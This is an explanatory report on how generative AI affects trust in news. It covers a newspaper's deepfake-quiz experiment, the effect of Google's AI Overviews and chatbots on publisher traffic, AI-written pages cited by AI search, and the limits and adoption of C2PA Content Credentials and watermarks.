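The experiment changed what readers believed about AI but not how carefully the newspaper checked its news, so it could not measure how well the newspaper keeps out AI-generated content. The result shows that these readers assumed their newspaper could do this, but they might stop assuming so if it published a few generated photographs by mistake. The invented example also assumes that the total amount of reading stays the same, whereas real readers can follow less news of any kind or settle for the answer at the top of a search page.

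Campante and colleagues also extend the model to prices. In this version, trustworthy outlets invest more in checking, which lets them charge more and still sell more, while weaker outlets have to cut their prices. If that happened, accurate news would become more expensive and access to it would narrow.

So far there is little sign that readers would pay more for trusted news. The AI quiz made no difference to what readers said they would pay for a subscription, and the estimate is precise enough to exclude an average rise of more than about 1.3%. *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news* (Price, 2025), a summary for a trade association of publishers, reports a 3.5% rise among readers who struggled with the quiz. But that subgroup was not randomly selected, and people who struggle to spot AI pictures may differ in other ways from people who struggle with the control quiz.

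### Readers who were already there

Of the 17,199 participants, 94% already subscribed, and about half were 60 or older. On average, they rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3, and it promotes itself to them with the line "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." These readers are among the people in Germany most likely to respond to doubt by reading the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Keeping a subscriber who might have left helps the newspaper but does not move anyone from the open web to a closed channel, so the 1,004 participants who did not subscribe matter more for the forecast. The slides give no separate results for them.

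The closest the experiment comes to testing outsiders is its comparison of heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day, with light readers, who averaged about one every three days. Both groups became equally worried about misinformation, but only heavy readers then visited more often, by 0.26 visits a day.

A 2.5% rise in visits among light readers would be less than a hundredth of a visit a day, far too small for the experiment to detect, and the margin of error allows for a rise of up to 20%. Their retention rose by 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 for heavy readers, but the two estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. The figures do rule out a large increase in visits, since even at the top of the range a worried light reader would have opened the newspaper only one extra time in a fortnight.

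Splitting readers by their interest in politics gives a more hopeful result for newspapers. Readers with little interest made 3.4% more visits and were 1.7 percentage points more likely to stay subscribed, while the gains for politically interested readers were smaller and could be due to chance. People who don't follow politics closely may be less able to judge a report on their own. The registry entry listed the comparison of heavy and light readers but not this one, so this result deserves somewhat less weight.

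The concern seems to have worn off. A February 2026 survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no difference in concern between the treatment and control groups (−0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11). Trust in the newspaper and the other outlets did not differ either. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of the original size. However, a gain in trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung would have been hard to detect, because its average rating was 2.997 out of 3.

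In ordinary life, people can encounter fakes repeatedly, and someone who sees one every week might stay worried, but only if they notice. According to heise online's *AI fraud*, a representative German survey in 2026 found that almost half of internet users claim they can recognise AI-generated content, while very few look closely. People who overestimate their ability to spot fakes have no reason to seek a newspaper's help.

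### Warning readers or teaching them

The quiz only told readers that they could not tell real from fake. Research on warnings suggests that this has a downside. *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), an online experiment on teaching people about generative AI, reports in its subtitle that such information "decreases believability of news". The experiment aimed to distinguish between the ability to tell true news from false and a general tendency to believe that news is false. Someone who merely becomes more suspicious will reject more genuine reports as well as more fakes, and is no better informed.

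In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), an experiment with 1,200 Americans, simple lessons improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in real images.

A newspaper that teaches its readers to spot fakes could earn their gratitude, or it could make itself less necessary. Results from the 2025 quiz hint at the second possibility. Readers who found the quiz hard visited more often afterwards and were more likely to keep their subscriptions, while other readers changed little. If self-doubt drives people to a trusted source, lessons that remove the doubt might also reduce visits.

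The team has since run a trial that could settle this. In late September 2025, Campante and colleagues (2025) registered *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, an experiment with the same newspaper's subscribers. They first planned to include about 100,000 subscribers and later about 150,000, split at random into three groups of 50,000. One group received an email with an article on how to recognise deepfake videos, which included a quiz. Another was emailed a different article, and the third received nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed, but neither the registry nor the July 2026 slides give any results.

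With 50,000 people in each group, the trial can measure cancellations about four times as precisely as the first experiment did. But many people don't open emails from a newspaper, which could erase much of that advantage. If one in ten read the article and it affected them as strongly as the quiz affected the readers in 2025, the difference between the full groups would be about 0.12 percentage points, no larger than the trial's standard error. A null result would then be weak evidence about the article's effect on the people who read it.

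### News habits outside the experiment

If many people were turning to trusted news because of doubts about AI, national surveys should show it. The best known are the surveys in dozens of countries that the Reuters Institute at Oxford University uses for its annual Digital News Report.

Survey answers fit Campante's idea. In the survey for the Reuters Institute's 2025 *Digital News Report*, people most often said they would check a doubtful story with a news source they trust. The report's writers discuss it on the institute's *Our podcast*, and Campante and colleagues show the same survey question on their slides.

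Payment figures do not fit so well with what people say in surveys. In 20 richer countries, 18% had paid for online news in the past year, according to the 2025 edition, and that share was no longer growing, although ChatGPT had been available for more than two years. News use on private messaging has not surged either. About a fifth of people used WhatsApp for news each week in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. But people can check a story with a newspaper now and then without subscribing, so they may mean what they say in surveys even if the payment figures don't reflect it.

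The Reuters Institute's podcast on the 2026 edition covers a continuing shift towards platforms, declining interest in news and a fall in trust, among other topics. Neither edition can separate AI from the other causes of these trends, several of which are older than ChatGPT. But the trends fit poorly with the forecast, since the Süddeutsche Zeitung's readers expected news on platforms to be the least reliable.

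The model predicts a different response from people who already distrust newspapers, because its readers turn to whichever source they believe is accurate, which need not be an edited one. Rasul (2025), in *It's All Fake News*, writes that people who grow sceptical of the established media turn to alternative channels, probably in part because they believe mainstream news is itself full of misinformation. A quiz full of convincing fakes could give such a reader another reason to cancel a subscription and join a Telegram group run by someone they know.

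## Google's AI Overviews and the traffic to websites

Websites have lost a large share of the visitors that Google used to send them. This could be because people have stopped trusting the open web, or because they find their answer on the search page and don't need to go further. In the second case, a site can lose readers without losing their trust. Since 2024 Google has placed an AI Overview, a summary with links to its sources, above the results of many searches. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, found an AI Overview on 43% of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

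### An experiment that hid the summary

Separating the two explanations requires changing the search page without changing the web. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 396 participants, chosen at random, Google looked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. The other 295 got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

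The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without one. The table shows the figures from the paper's June revision, as reported by PPC Land.

| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, not counting ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
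| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

An Overview therefore cut clicks by 39.8% and raised zero-click searches, in which the user opens no result, by 34.5%. (The first version of the paper, from April, gave 38% and 33%.) Where Google produced no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension changed nothing else. Clicks on ads and the number of searches did not change. Liu cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, that also found a cut in clicks of about 40%.

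Users reported no benefit from the summaries, as both groups gave the same ratings at the end for satisfaction, information quality and how easy the information was to find.

### Convenience explains more than distrust

Distrust of websites can't explain why the people without Overviews opened two thirds more pages than the people with them. Both groups searched the same web, and random assignment made them similar in their opinions of it. Someone who avoids unfamiliar sites because AI might have written them would still avoid them if the summary were removed.

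The Overview reduced clicks mainly when it was at the top of the page. There, users clicked 0.32 times per search, against 0.60 with the Overview hidden. When it was further down, they clicked 0.68 times, against 0.69. People who wanted Google's answer because they distrusted websites would presumably scroll a little to find it. This comparison is weaker than the main one because Google chooses the position, and may put the summary lower for searches that need a website anyway. Google's own text now usually has the top place on the page, so the result does fit the behavior of the students Hargittai and colleagues observed in 2010, who relied on Google's ranking to judge what was credible.

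Trust in AI seems to play a smaller part. The April version found some evidence that Overviews displaced more clicks among people who were comfortable with AI tools and among older people. Before the experiment, participants' trust in AI-generated information was moderate, at about 3.4 out of 5. People whom the extension sent to AI Mode liked it much less than ordinary search. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group, which averaged about 4 out of 5. They also clicked less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 in the control group.

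The experiment can't rule out a general loss of trust in websites, because that would affect both groups equally. It measures only the effect of an Overview when one appears. The participants were desktop users recruited through a paid research platform, and people may behave differently on a phone.

### Google's reply

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has said that the clicks that remain after an Overview are "higher-quality clicks" from people who know what they want. If so, Overviews mostly remove idle clicks, and the extra visits in the group without Overviews should have been worse than average. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people in each group went back to the results, how often they left a page within ten seconds, and how long they stayed, and found no differences.

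Google also objected to an earlier study by the Pew Research Center, saying it used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew had followed the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. Fortune (2025) reported that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Google had a point, because Pew compared different searches, and Google may write summaries mainly for questions that need no click.

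The experiment allows a check on that objection. With the Overview hidden, searches that would have had one led to an average of 0.61 clicks in the April version, and other searches led to 0.63 to 0.66. These rates are similar, so the Overviews probably caused most of the difference that Pew saw.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which also used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans, found that when people saw an AI Overview, they clicked a source cited in it only about 1% of the time.

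Search-marketing firms have published larger figures. PPC Land reports that Seer Interactive found click-through rates on queries with an Overview fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025 across 42 client organisations. But clicks on ads for the same queries fell by 68%, and Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not affect ads. Something else probably reduced clicks on those pages, and it may account for part of the 61% too. Ahrefs estimated in February 2026 that an Overview reduces clicks on the top-ranked page by 58%, but that page has the most clicks to lose. The first result also lost the most in the experiment, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12.

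### How much of the loss an Overview can explain

The effect on a whole site depends on how many of its queries show an Overview:

fall in search visits = share of queries with an Overview × cut in clicks on those queries

If 40% of a site's search queries show an AI Overview and each of those queries loses 39.8% of its clicks, the site loses about 16% of its search visits. In the experiment, clicks fell by a similar share, from about 64 per 100 searches to about 54. Of those 100 searches, 41 had an Overview and led to about 15 clicks, compared with about 25 without it. The other 59 led to about 38 clicks either way.

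Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found far larger losses over two years, of 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. *A 2026 study of search behavior* (Kalau, 2026) repeats the figure for small publishers. The table shows how large an effect Overviews would have needed to cause these losses on their own, and how much of the losses would remain unexplained if Overviews appeared on 40% of queries.

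| Publishers | Fall in search referrals over two years | Share of queries that would need an Overview to explain it all | Cut that other causes must have made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 151% (impossible) | 52% |
| Medium | 47% | 118% (impossible) | 37% |
| Large | 22% | 55% | 7% |

The last column shows how much other causes must have cut the traffic that remained after Overviews reduced it by 16%. For small publishers, that further cut is more than half.

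A site that mainly answers factual questions could lose more than 16%. In the June revision, Overviews clearly reduced clicks on informational searches, which made up 71% of the total. There was no clear reduction for searches for a particular site or for something to buy, but those samples were small. If all of a site's queries had an Overview at the top, the site would lose about 47% of its search visits, based on the drop from 0.60 clicks to 0.32, which is still less than 60%.

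However, a 40% share is too high for most of the period, because Overviews appeared on only 15% of American searches in mid-2025. At that level they would remove about 6% of visits. Digital Content Next, a trade association of American publishers, surveyed its members at about that time and found a median fall of 10% in referrals from Google over a year, so the gap between the estimated and reported losses is much smaller.

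Losses have since accelerated. Seer saw signs in early 2026 that click-through rates were levelling off, but Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reported in September that the yearly fall had grown to 40%. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reports that search's share of page views fell to 12% in the third quarter, from 21% a year earlier. The publishers' overall traffic held steady, so page views from search must have fallen by about 43%. Over the same year, the share of searches with an Overview rose from 15% to 43%. By the same formula, this would have cut search visits by about 12%. The real effect on publishers may be larger, since news and advice sites depend on informational searches, but it would have to be more than three times as large to explain the whole fall.

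### The other causes

Searches without a click were becoming more common long before Overviews. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm SparkToro that 49% of Google searches ended without a click in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in the first four months of 2026. The share rose by a little over two points a year until 2024 and by roughly four points a year after that. Overviews probably sped up a trend that Google had encouraged for years by showing the weather, sports scores and short excerpts on its own page.

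Some publishers' losses also began too early for AI Overviews to explain them fully. UCLA Anderson Review notes that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, after which the company cut 21% of its staff. Overviews existed only in the last of those three years.

Weaker reading habits are another cause of falling traffic, and the one closest to the forecast that people are losing faith in websites. Clarkson-Bennett (2026) argues in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that direct and branded traffic (people who go straight to a publisher or search for it by name) had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. Readers who stop looking for a newspaper by name have lost the habit or the interest, which has little to do with AI Overviews. But Southern reports that direct visits to publishers have grown while search traffic declined.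 Both can be true if the long decline in direct traffic has recently reversed.

Southern also reports growth in "dark social", visits whose source the publisher can't see, often because someone shared the link in a private message. These are the only traffic figures here that suggest a move towards closed channels or familiar names. But readers may go straight to sites they know simply because search gives them fewer links, whether or not they trust other sites.

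Total readership is harder to judge. A chart in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows visits to top American news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The United States held a presidential election in November 2024, so that starting point makes earlier traffic look higher than usual. Chartbeat's total for North American publishers, which held steady, starts from an ordinary summer.

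### Wikipedia and Reddit

Wikipedia has lost human readers while remaining one of the sources that AI answers use most. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated Google's part in this by comparing English articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers presumably saw no Overviews. Overviews reduced visits from search to the English articles by about 5%. (The paper's two estimates are 5.45% and 4.82%.)

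According to industry reports cited in the paper, search brings Wikipedia 70% to 80% of its traffic, so a 5% fall in search visits reduces total traffic by about 4%. That is roughly half the fall Wikimedia reported, though the periods differ. The effect on searches that showed an Overview must be larger than 5%, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, where Overviews first appeared, and the data include other search engines. Unlike the experiment, this comparison can't separate the effect of Overviews from other changes that affected English articles at the same time.

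By contrast, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) found that Overviews increased comments by 12% in the Reddit communities they could cite. A summary can state a fact completely, but it can convey only part of how forty people coped with a difficult landlord, so some readers follow the link and join in. AI Mode, which lets users ask further questions, largely erased the gain. If conversational search spreads, hosting personal accounts may protect a site less than it does now.

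### Chatbots as the new intermediary

Chatbots send even fewer visitors to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households on desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries involved a visit to an outside website. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74% never followed a link from it in those ten months, compared with 10% for Google. Sessions and queries are not directly comparable, because a session can contain several questions, and some, such as a request to draft an email, need no website.

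Reference, academic and software sites get a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while sites funded by advertising get a smaller share. Publishers that need steady traffic to earn any money therefore lose the most.

Use of ChatGPT for search has grown quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. If those requests led to visits at the rates Shi and colleagues measured, ChatGPT would send websites about 3.5% as many visitors as Google does. For a publisher that gets 12% of its page views from search, ChatGPT would supply about 0.4% of the total. This estimate is rough, but consistent with Chartbeat's finding that chatbots supply less than 1% of publishers' page views.

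Websites may lose more traffic when people use chatbots instead of searching Google. Households that started using ChatGPT searched a little more at first. After 20 to 30 weeks, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of the earlier average, compared with households that had not yet adopted it. Households choose when to adopt, so the drop may partly reflect other changes in their lives. Shi and colleagues therefore also studied what happened after OpenAI opened its search feature to people without an account on 5 February 2025. Conventional searches did not fall detectably overall, but households that had searched little before cut theirs by about 36%.

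In those months at most 8% of active households visited ChatGPT. Even if all of them had searched 39% less, total searches would have fallen by only about 3%. Chatbots therefore explain little of publishers' traffic losses up to mid-2025. They could explain more of the steeper fall since then, given OpenAI's figure for its search volume.

### What AI search cites

When an assistant reads the web on someone's behalf, the main trust signal left is the list of sources beside the answer.

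Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, estimated how many of those sources were written by AI. They put 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 different pages that the answers cited. They could extract the text of 19,154 pages, and the detector Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-written.

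| Assistant | Share of cited sources that Pangram flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

These shares are somewhat low because Allaham and Diakopoulos calculated them out of everything each assistant cited, including pages they could not extract. The audit covered Gemini's chatbot, not the Overviews in Google's search results, which may choose sources differently.

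The 16% is probably too low as well. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. At that miss rate, the true share is about 23% (16 / 0.69) if Pangram never flags human text by mistake, and about 18% if it wrongly flags 4.5% of human pages, as the free version did in Visokay and colleagues' tests. Visokay and colleagues estimated that 33% of English pages contained AI text in August 2026, some months after the audit. AI search therefore seems to cite machine-written pages somewhat less often than they occur on the web, but it still cites many of them.

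AI-written pages can be accurate, and Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in false claims as AI text spread. But an answer with nine citations looks as if nine people researched the question. Some of the cited pages may be AI summaries of one another, and hardly anyone clicks through to check.

A government address beside an answer still gives readers some reason for confidence that an unknown domain doesn't. The 25 domains that the assistants cited most often supplied 24% of all citations but only 3% of the AI-written sources. Government sites accounted for a third of the citations in this group and Wikipedia for 15%, while news outlets were scarce. The rest of the AI-written sources came from the thousands of other domains, 59% of which the assistants cited only once.

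Good sources don't guarantee a good Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* cites research on searches about baby care and pregnancy, where Overviews appeared in 84% of results, gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google says it shows Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" but doesn't publish its criteria.

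### Publishers can now leave, and almost none have

Until 2026, a publisher could keep its pages out of Overviews only by making them less visible in ordinary search. It could remove them from Google altogether or forbid Google to show any excerpt, which left only a headline in the results. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites a 2019 Google experiment in which a similar display cut traffic to news publishers by 45%. Blocking Google's crawler for AI training does not affect Overviews.

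On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without a penalty in search. Google released a setting for this to some British site owners on 17 June and to all websites worldwide on 31 August. Google says that using the setting does not affect a site's ranking.

If websites had been supplying Overviews against their will, many should have opted out in September. Liu looked for such sites among 22,000 that already blocked at least one AI crawler and so had the clearest record of refusing AI. Only a site's owner can see the opt-out setting, but others can detect its use because the site keeps its rank in the ordinary results and disappears from the Overview's sources. Zyppy, a search-marketing firm, publicly tried the setting for four weeks. Before the trial, Overviews cited it on 6 of the 10 results pages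 where it ranked in the top ten. During the trial, they cited it on none of 7 such pages.

A week after the setting opened, Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of the AI-blocking sites for which Liu had full records. By mid-November the share of sites that went uncited had not risen among either small or large sites. Liu also compared blocking sites with others on the same results pages before and after 31 August, and found that Overviews cited the typical blocking site about one percentage point more often than before, on a base of 43%. Amazon's citation rate fell from 60% to 25% in the first week, but apparently because Google had changed how it picks sources, since the rates for eBay and Home Depot, which don't block Google's training crawler, fell as far.

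Few sites opt out of AI Overviews because a site gains little by doing so alone. Agarwal and Sen point out that the Overview stays on the page whichever sites it cites, so a publisher that opts out still loses clicks to the summary. It also gives up its links inside the summary, where such links accounted for about 8% of all clicks in their data, and a competitor takes its place. Publishers might gain if they all opted out together, but no single publisher can make that happen. According to trade press reports that Liu cites, Google also pays about a hundred invited publishers when their content contributes to an AI answer, which gives them a reason to stay.

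Publishers that stay may therefore still be unhappy. The open web has not closed itself to Google's summaries so far, though the first eleven weeks are a short test. The right to leave may still help large publishers negotiate payment, since their threat to withhold content was not credible when it meant vanishing from search.

The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' content for Overviews without letting them refuse, and it has not reached a decision. It sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out setting, with answers due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). Google opened the setting outside Britain three days after that deadline, so most publishers had to judge it before they could try it. In October, five French publisher groups added a complaint with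 evidence from the launch of Overviews in France on 22 July (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Fines in the case can reach 10% of Google's global revenue. A separate European ruling against Google's search business, with a fine of €460 million, does not cover Overviews (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*).

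Turkey has gone further than Britain on payment to publishers. On 8 October its competition board adopted an interim order that requires Google to let news publishers refuse AI use without losing visibility, to treat them equally, and to reflect the economic value of their content. Rijo (2026), in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*, notes that the announcement sets no deadline and no technical method. In Britain, Google's present setting covers only a whole site or a section of one, but Google must offer control over single pages by March 2027. A publisher could then keep an expensive investigation out of the summaries and leave its recipes in.

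## Content Credentials: signed records of where media came from

When someone copies a news photograph into a social media feed, it loses the web address and masthead that showed who published it. Content Credentials are meant to keep that information with the file. They are signed records of provenance, meaning where a picture, video or recording came from and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony.

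The project is older than ChatGPT. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, in 2019, and C2PA dates from 2021. According to the initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, digital media had a trust problem before generative AI, which sped up the response.

### One photograph, from camera to screen

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. Under the process that C2PA describes, the picture goes through eight steps.

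1. The camera writes a list of statements about the picture, called assertions. They might give the camera's model, the time, the place, and the fact that a camera captured the image from real life.
2. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a different picture with the same one.
3. It combines the assertions and the hash into one record and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A certificate from an approved authority links that key to the camera.
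4. It embeds the signed record in the image file.
5. At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and darkens its corners. The old hash no longer fits the picture, so the editing program checks the old record and writes a new one. In C2PA's guidance for developers, the new record lists both edits and names the original as its parent. The program signs it with its own key.
6. The newspaper can add its name, signed with a separate certificate. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of verified publishers for this purpose.
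7. The newspaper posts the picture on LinkedIn, which checks that the hash fits the picture, the signature fits the record and the certificate is trustworthy.
8. If everything fits, LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on the picture. A reader who clicks on it can see which tool made the picture and who owns the signing certificate.

Readers cannot repeat the check in step 5, because the finished file does not contain the full original. They have to rely on the editing program's note that the original was valid at the time. If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the crop will not appear in the record. Whoever signs the next version then vouches for a picture with an unrecorded crop.

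### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has since altered the protected parts of the file. The holder is usually a device or a program, since C2PA now lets only approved products sign the main record. A picture can therefore have a valid signature from an editing program without any named person or publisher. Checks on who runs a social media account are separate.

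*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a signature shows that the metadata is unmodified and came from a certain key, but not that the assertions are accurate. The photographer could still have staged the flood or named the wrong town in the caption.

A photographer could also point a signing camera at a screen showing an AI-generated flood. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution is meant to prevent this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional, but as of December 2026 it covers only still images.

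In practice, a signature leaves readers to judge the signer instead of the picture. C2PA notes that a reader who knows a publisher can confirm that a picture came from it, while a signature from an unknown party may not be useful to the reader. In Spence's terms, the record lets readers connect a picture to its publisher's reputation, but it cannot give a reputation to anyone who lacks one.

### Recovering a lost record with a watermark

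Removing a record is easy, and C2PA's security documentation states that the design offers no protection against it. Many removals are accidental, because websites often drop such data when they shrink an image. LinkedIn strips the record from the same copy of the image on which it displays the Content Credentials pin.

A watermark survives many such changes because it is in the picture itself. Software slightly alters the pixels in a pattern that people cannot see but a decoder can detect. Google's SynthID is the best-known watermark. The company's Gemini applies both SynthID and a signed record to the images it generates, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same.

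A watermark that carries an identifier can lead back to a lost record. The tool that makes the picture stores a copy of the record in a database and hides the record's identifier in the pixels. A screenshot of the picture loses the embedded record, but a checking program can read the identifier from the screenshot, fetch the stored copy, and compare the thumbnail in it with the picture. A fingerprint can also lead back to the record, without altering the picture, because the program calculates it from the image and looks for a match in a registry.

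In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend combining a signed record with a watermark. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for a confident public verdict, but useful to investigators who examine a picture by hand. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so its warnings about the technology's limits carry some weight.

If a company publishes its watermarking method, forgers can work out how to remove the mark, so Adobe's open TrustMark system protects only against accidental loss. If the method stays secret, anyone checking a file has to use each company's own service to look for its mark. A public detector also helps attackers, who can keep altering a picture until the detector stops finding the mark. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making a detector public.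 OpenAI already offers a public verification tool.

All watermark detectors also produce some false positives and false negatives, so a match is weaker evidence than a valid signature. The two can conflict, as when an AI-generated picture carries a watermark from the model and a valid signed record that doesn't mention AI.

### How far the chain reaches

A record helps a reader only if every step from the camera to the screen works. IPTC's July 2026 list of users has entries for each step, but adoption is incomplete at every one.

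| Link | Working examples | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and phones | Models from Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony, and Google's Pixel phones | The cameras are mostly high-end models, and Leica and Nikon use older versions of the standard |
| AI tools | OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft | Meta's AI site appeared not to attach records in March 2026 |
| Publishers | France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast | Few news images carry a record |
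| Platforms | LinkedIn shows the pin, and TikTok reads records to label AI content | Many platforms strip records or don't show them |
| Readers | A browser extension shows the pin on any site | Most sites show nothing without one |

More organisations are joining the Content Credentials effort. The British government began a trial on some of its own content in October 2026, and *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (gen-ai.news, 2026) lists Apple among the companies now engaging with it.

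PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, from June 2025, describes a deadlock in which camera makers and news publications were each waiting for the other to adopt the system. Google has since built signing into an ordinary phone, the Pixel 10. But newsrooms still have trouble with the standard because it affects every stage of their work. According to Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, participants in a June 2026 event found it difficult to implement.

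IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* measures how many records survive on published pages. By 1 July 2026, its crawler had checked 6,845 images and found a record on 15 of them, or 0.22%. Thirteen passed every check. One image had changed after signing, which usually happens when a website's delivery network recompresses an image, and another had an expired certificate.

The share among authentic photographs is probably even lower. OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva, a design tool, two. No camera maker had signed any. The share falls to 0.13% without OpenAI's images, and to 0.07% without IPTC's as well. The sample is small, and seven of the eight sites with records are news outlets, so the share across the whole web could differ.

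If each step between camera and reader adopts Content Credentials only partially, few photographs will reach the reader with a visible record. For example, if half of all photographs got a record at capture, newsrooms preserved half of those records, platforms kept half of the remainder on upload, and readers' screens displayed half of what was left, only about 6% of photographs would reach the reader with a visible record. For 95% to do so, each of the four steps would have to work almost 99% of the time.

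### What a missing record tells a reader

The system's advocates hope that readers will eventually distrust pictures that lack a record. Whether they should depends on how many authentic pictures have one. If no fake picture carries a valid record, the arithmetic is simple:

likelihood ratio of a missing record = 1 / (1 − share of authentic pictures with a record)

Here the ratio compares fakes with authentic pictures. The table applies it to an invented set of 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake.

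| Share of authentic pictures with a record | Likelihood ratio of a missing record | Authentic pictures without a record | Chance that a picture without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.002 | 898 | 10% |
| 50% | 2 | 450 | 18% |
| 95% | 20 | 45 | 69% |

At IPTC's adoption figure, a missing record doesn't help the reader judge whether a picture is genuine. At 50% adoption, it would be a reason to check the picture more closely. Even at 95%, nearly a third of the pictures without a record would be genuine, and these would probably come disproportionately from people with old phones or a reason to hide their identity.

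The presence of a record can be informative much earlier than its absence, provided forgeries are rare. If 0.22% of authentic pictures carry a record and 0.22% of fakes carry a forged one, the record doesn't help readers tell them apart. If adoption rises to 50% and forgery stays at 0.22%, a record is 227 times as common among authentic pictures as among fakes. While adoption is low, a small number of successful forgeries can therefore make records uninformative.

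C2PA and IPTC differ about what a missing record should mean. Asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe" and says it does not want to create a two-tier system. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. IPTC's position fits the system's needs better, because a forger can always strip a record and loses nothing by doing so until people distrust media without one. But C2PA's worry is also justified, because the 45 genuine pictures in the table would then be distrusted too.

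### Platform labels for AI content

Companies also use Content Credentials to flag AI-generated pictures. PetaPixel argued in 2025 that this shift was a mistake, because it is easy to prove that a photo is real and unchanged but very hard to prove that one is fake. Incentives support this view, since a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to preserve its record, while someone passing off an AI picture as real has a reason to remove its label.

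Platforms often fail to label AI-generated media even when nobody is trying to evade labelling. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled only 169 posts (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own.

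In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

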